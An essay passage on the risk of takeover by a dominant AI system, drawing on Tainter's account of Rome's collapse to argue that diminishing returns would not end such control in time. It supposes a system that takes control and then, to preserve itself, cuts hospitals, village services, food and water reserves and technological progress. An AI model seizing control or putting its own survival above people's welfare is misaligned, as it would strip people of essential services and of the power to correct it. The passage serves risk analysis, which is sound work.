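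The limit might arrive long after the system had taken control. Tainter observes that societies with large reserves can endure declining returns for centuries. Suppose that running itself takes 10% of a system's output at first, and that this share grows by 2% a year, to 10.2% in the second year. Running the system would use up all of its output after about 116 years. To win control, it would only have to stay ahead of its rivals for a few years. People therefore shouldn't rely on diminishing returns to prevent a takeover, or to end one within their lifetimes.

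AI might also shorten the delay. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that AI could make technological and social change exceptionally fast. If the burden grew by 20% a year instead of 2%, it would use up the system's output in about 13 years.

Surviving early crises would not prove that the system was safe. According to Tainter, the invasions that were disastrous for Rome in the early fifth century were smaller than those its armies had defeated in the late third.

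If costs rose, the system might try to save itself by cutting services, and which ones it cut would depend on its goals. If those goals gave little weight to people's welfare, hospitals and services to remote villages might be among the first cut. If it halted technological progress to stay stable, people would also get no new cures.

People under a dominant AI system might have little power to object. Tainter suggests that European peasants gained nothing by abandoning one ruler for a similar one, and so demanded a larger share in decisions. But those rulers needed the peasants' taxes and labour. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that refusing to work for an institution run by loyal AI would not significantly harm it. They add that such an institution could still let people change it by voting, but its founders would have to include that power from the start.

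The collapse of an economy run by AI could be worse for people than the collapse of Rome. Tainter notes that some late Romans supported the invaders against their own expensive government. But most Romans lived on the land and could grow food. Tainter expects a collapse of industrial society to bring "overwhelming loss of life", because so many people cannot feed themselves. If AI ran the economy, even fewer people might know how to run a farm, a waterworks or a power grid.

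Local reserves would reduce the danger. A town could store three months of food and keep a water supply that its residents knew how to operate by hand. But in most years these would look wasteful, so a system short of resources might cut them first, just as people became more likely to need them.
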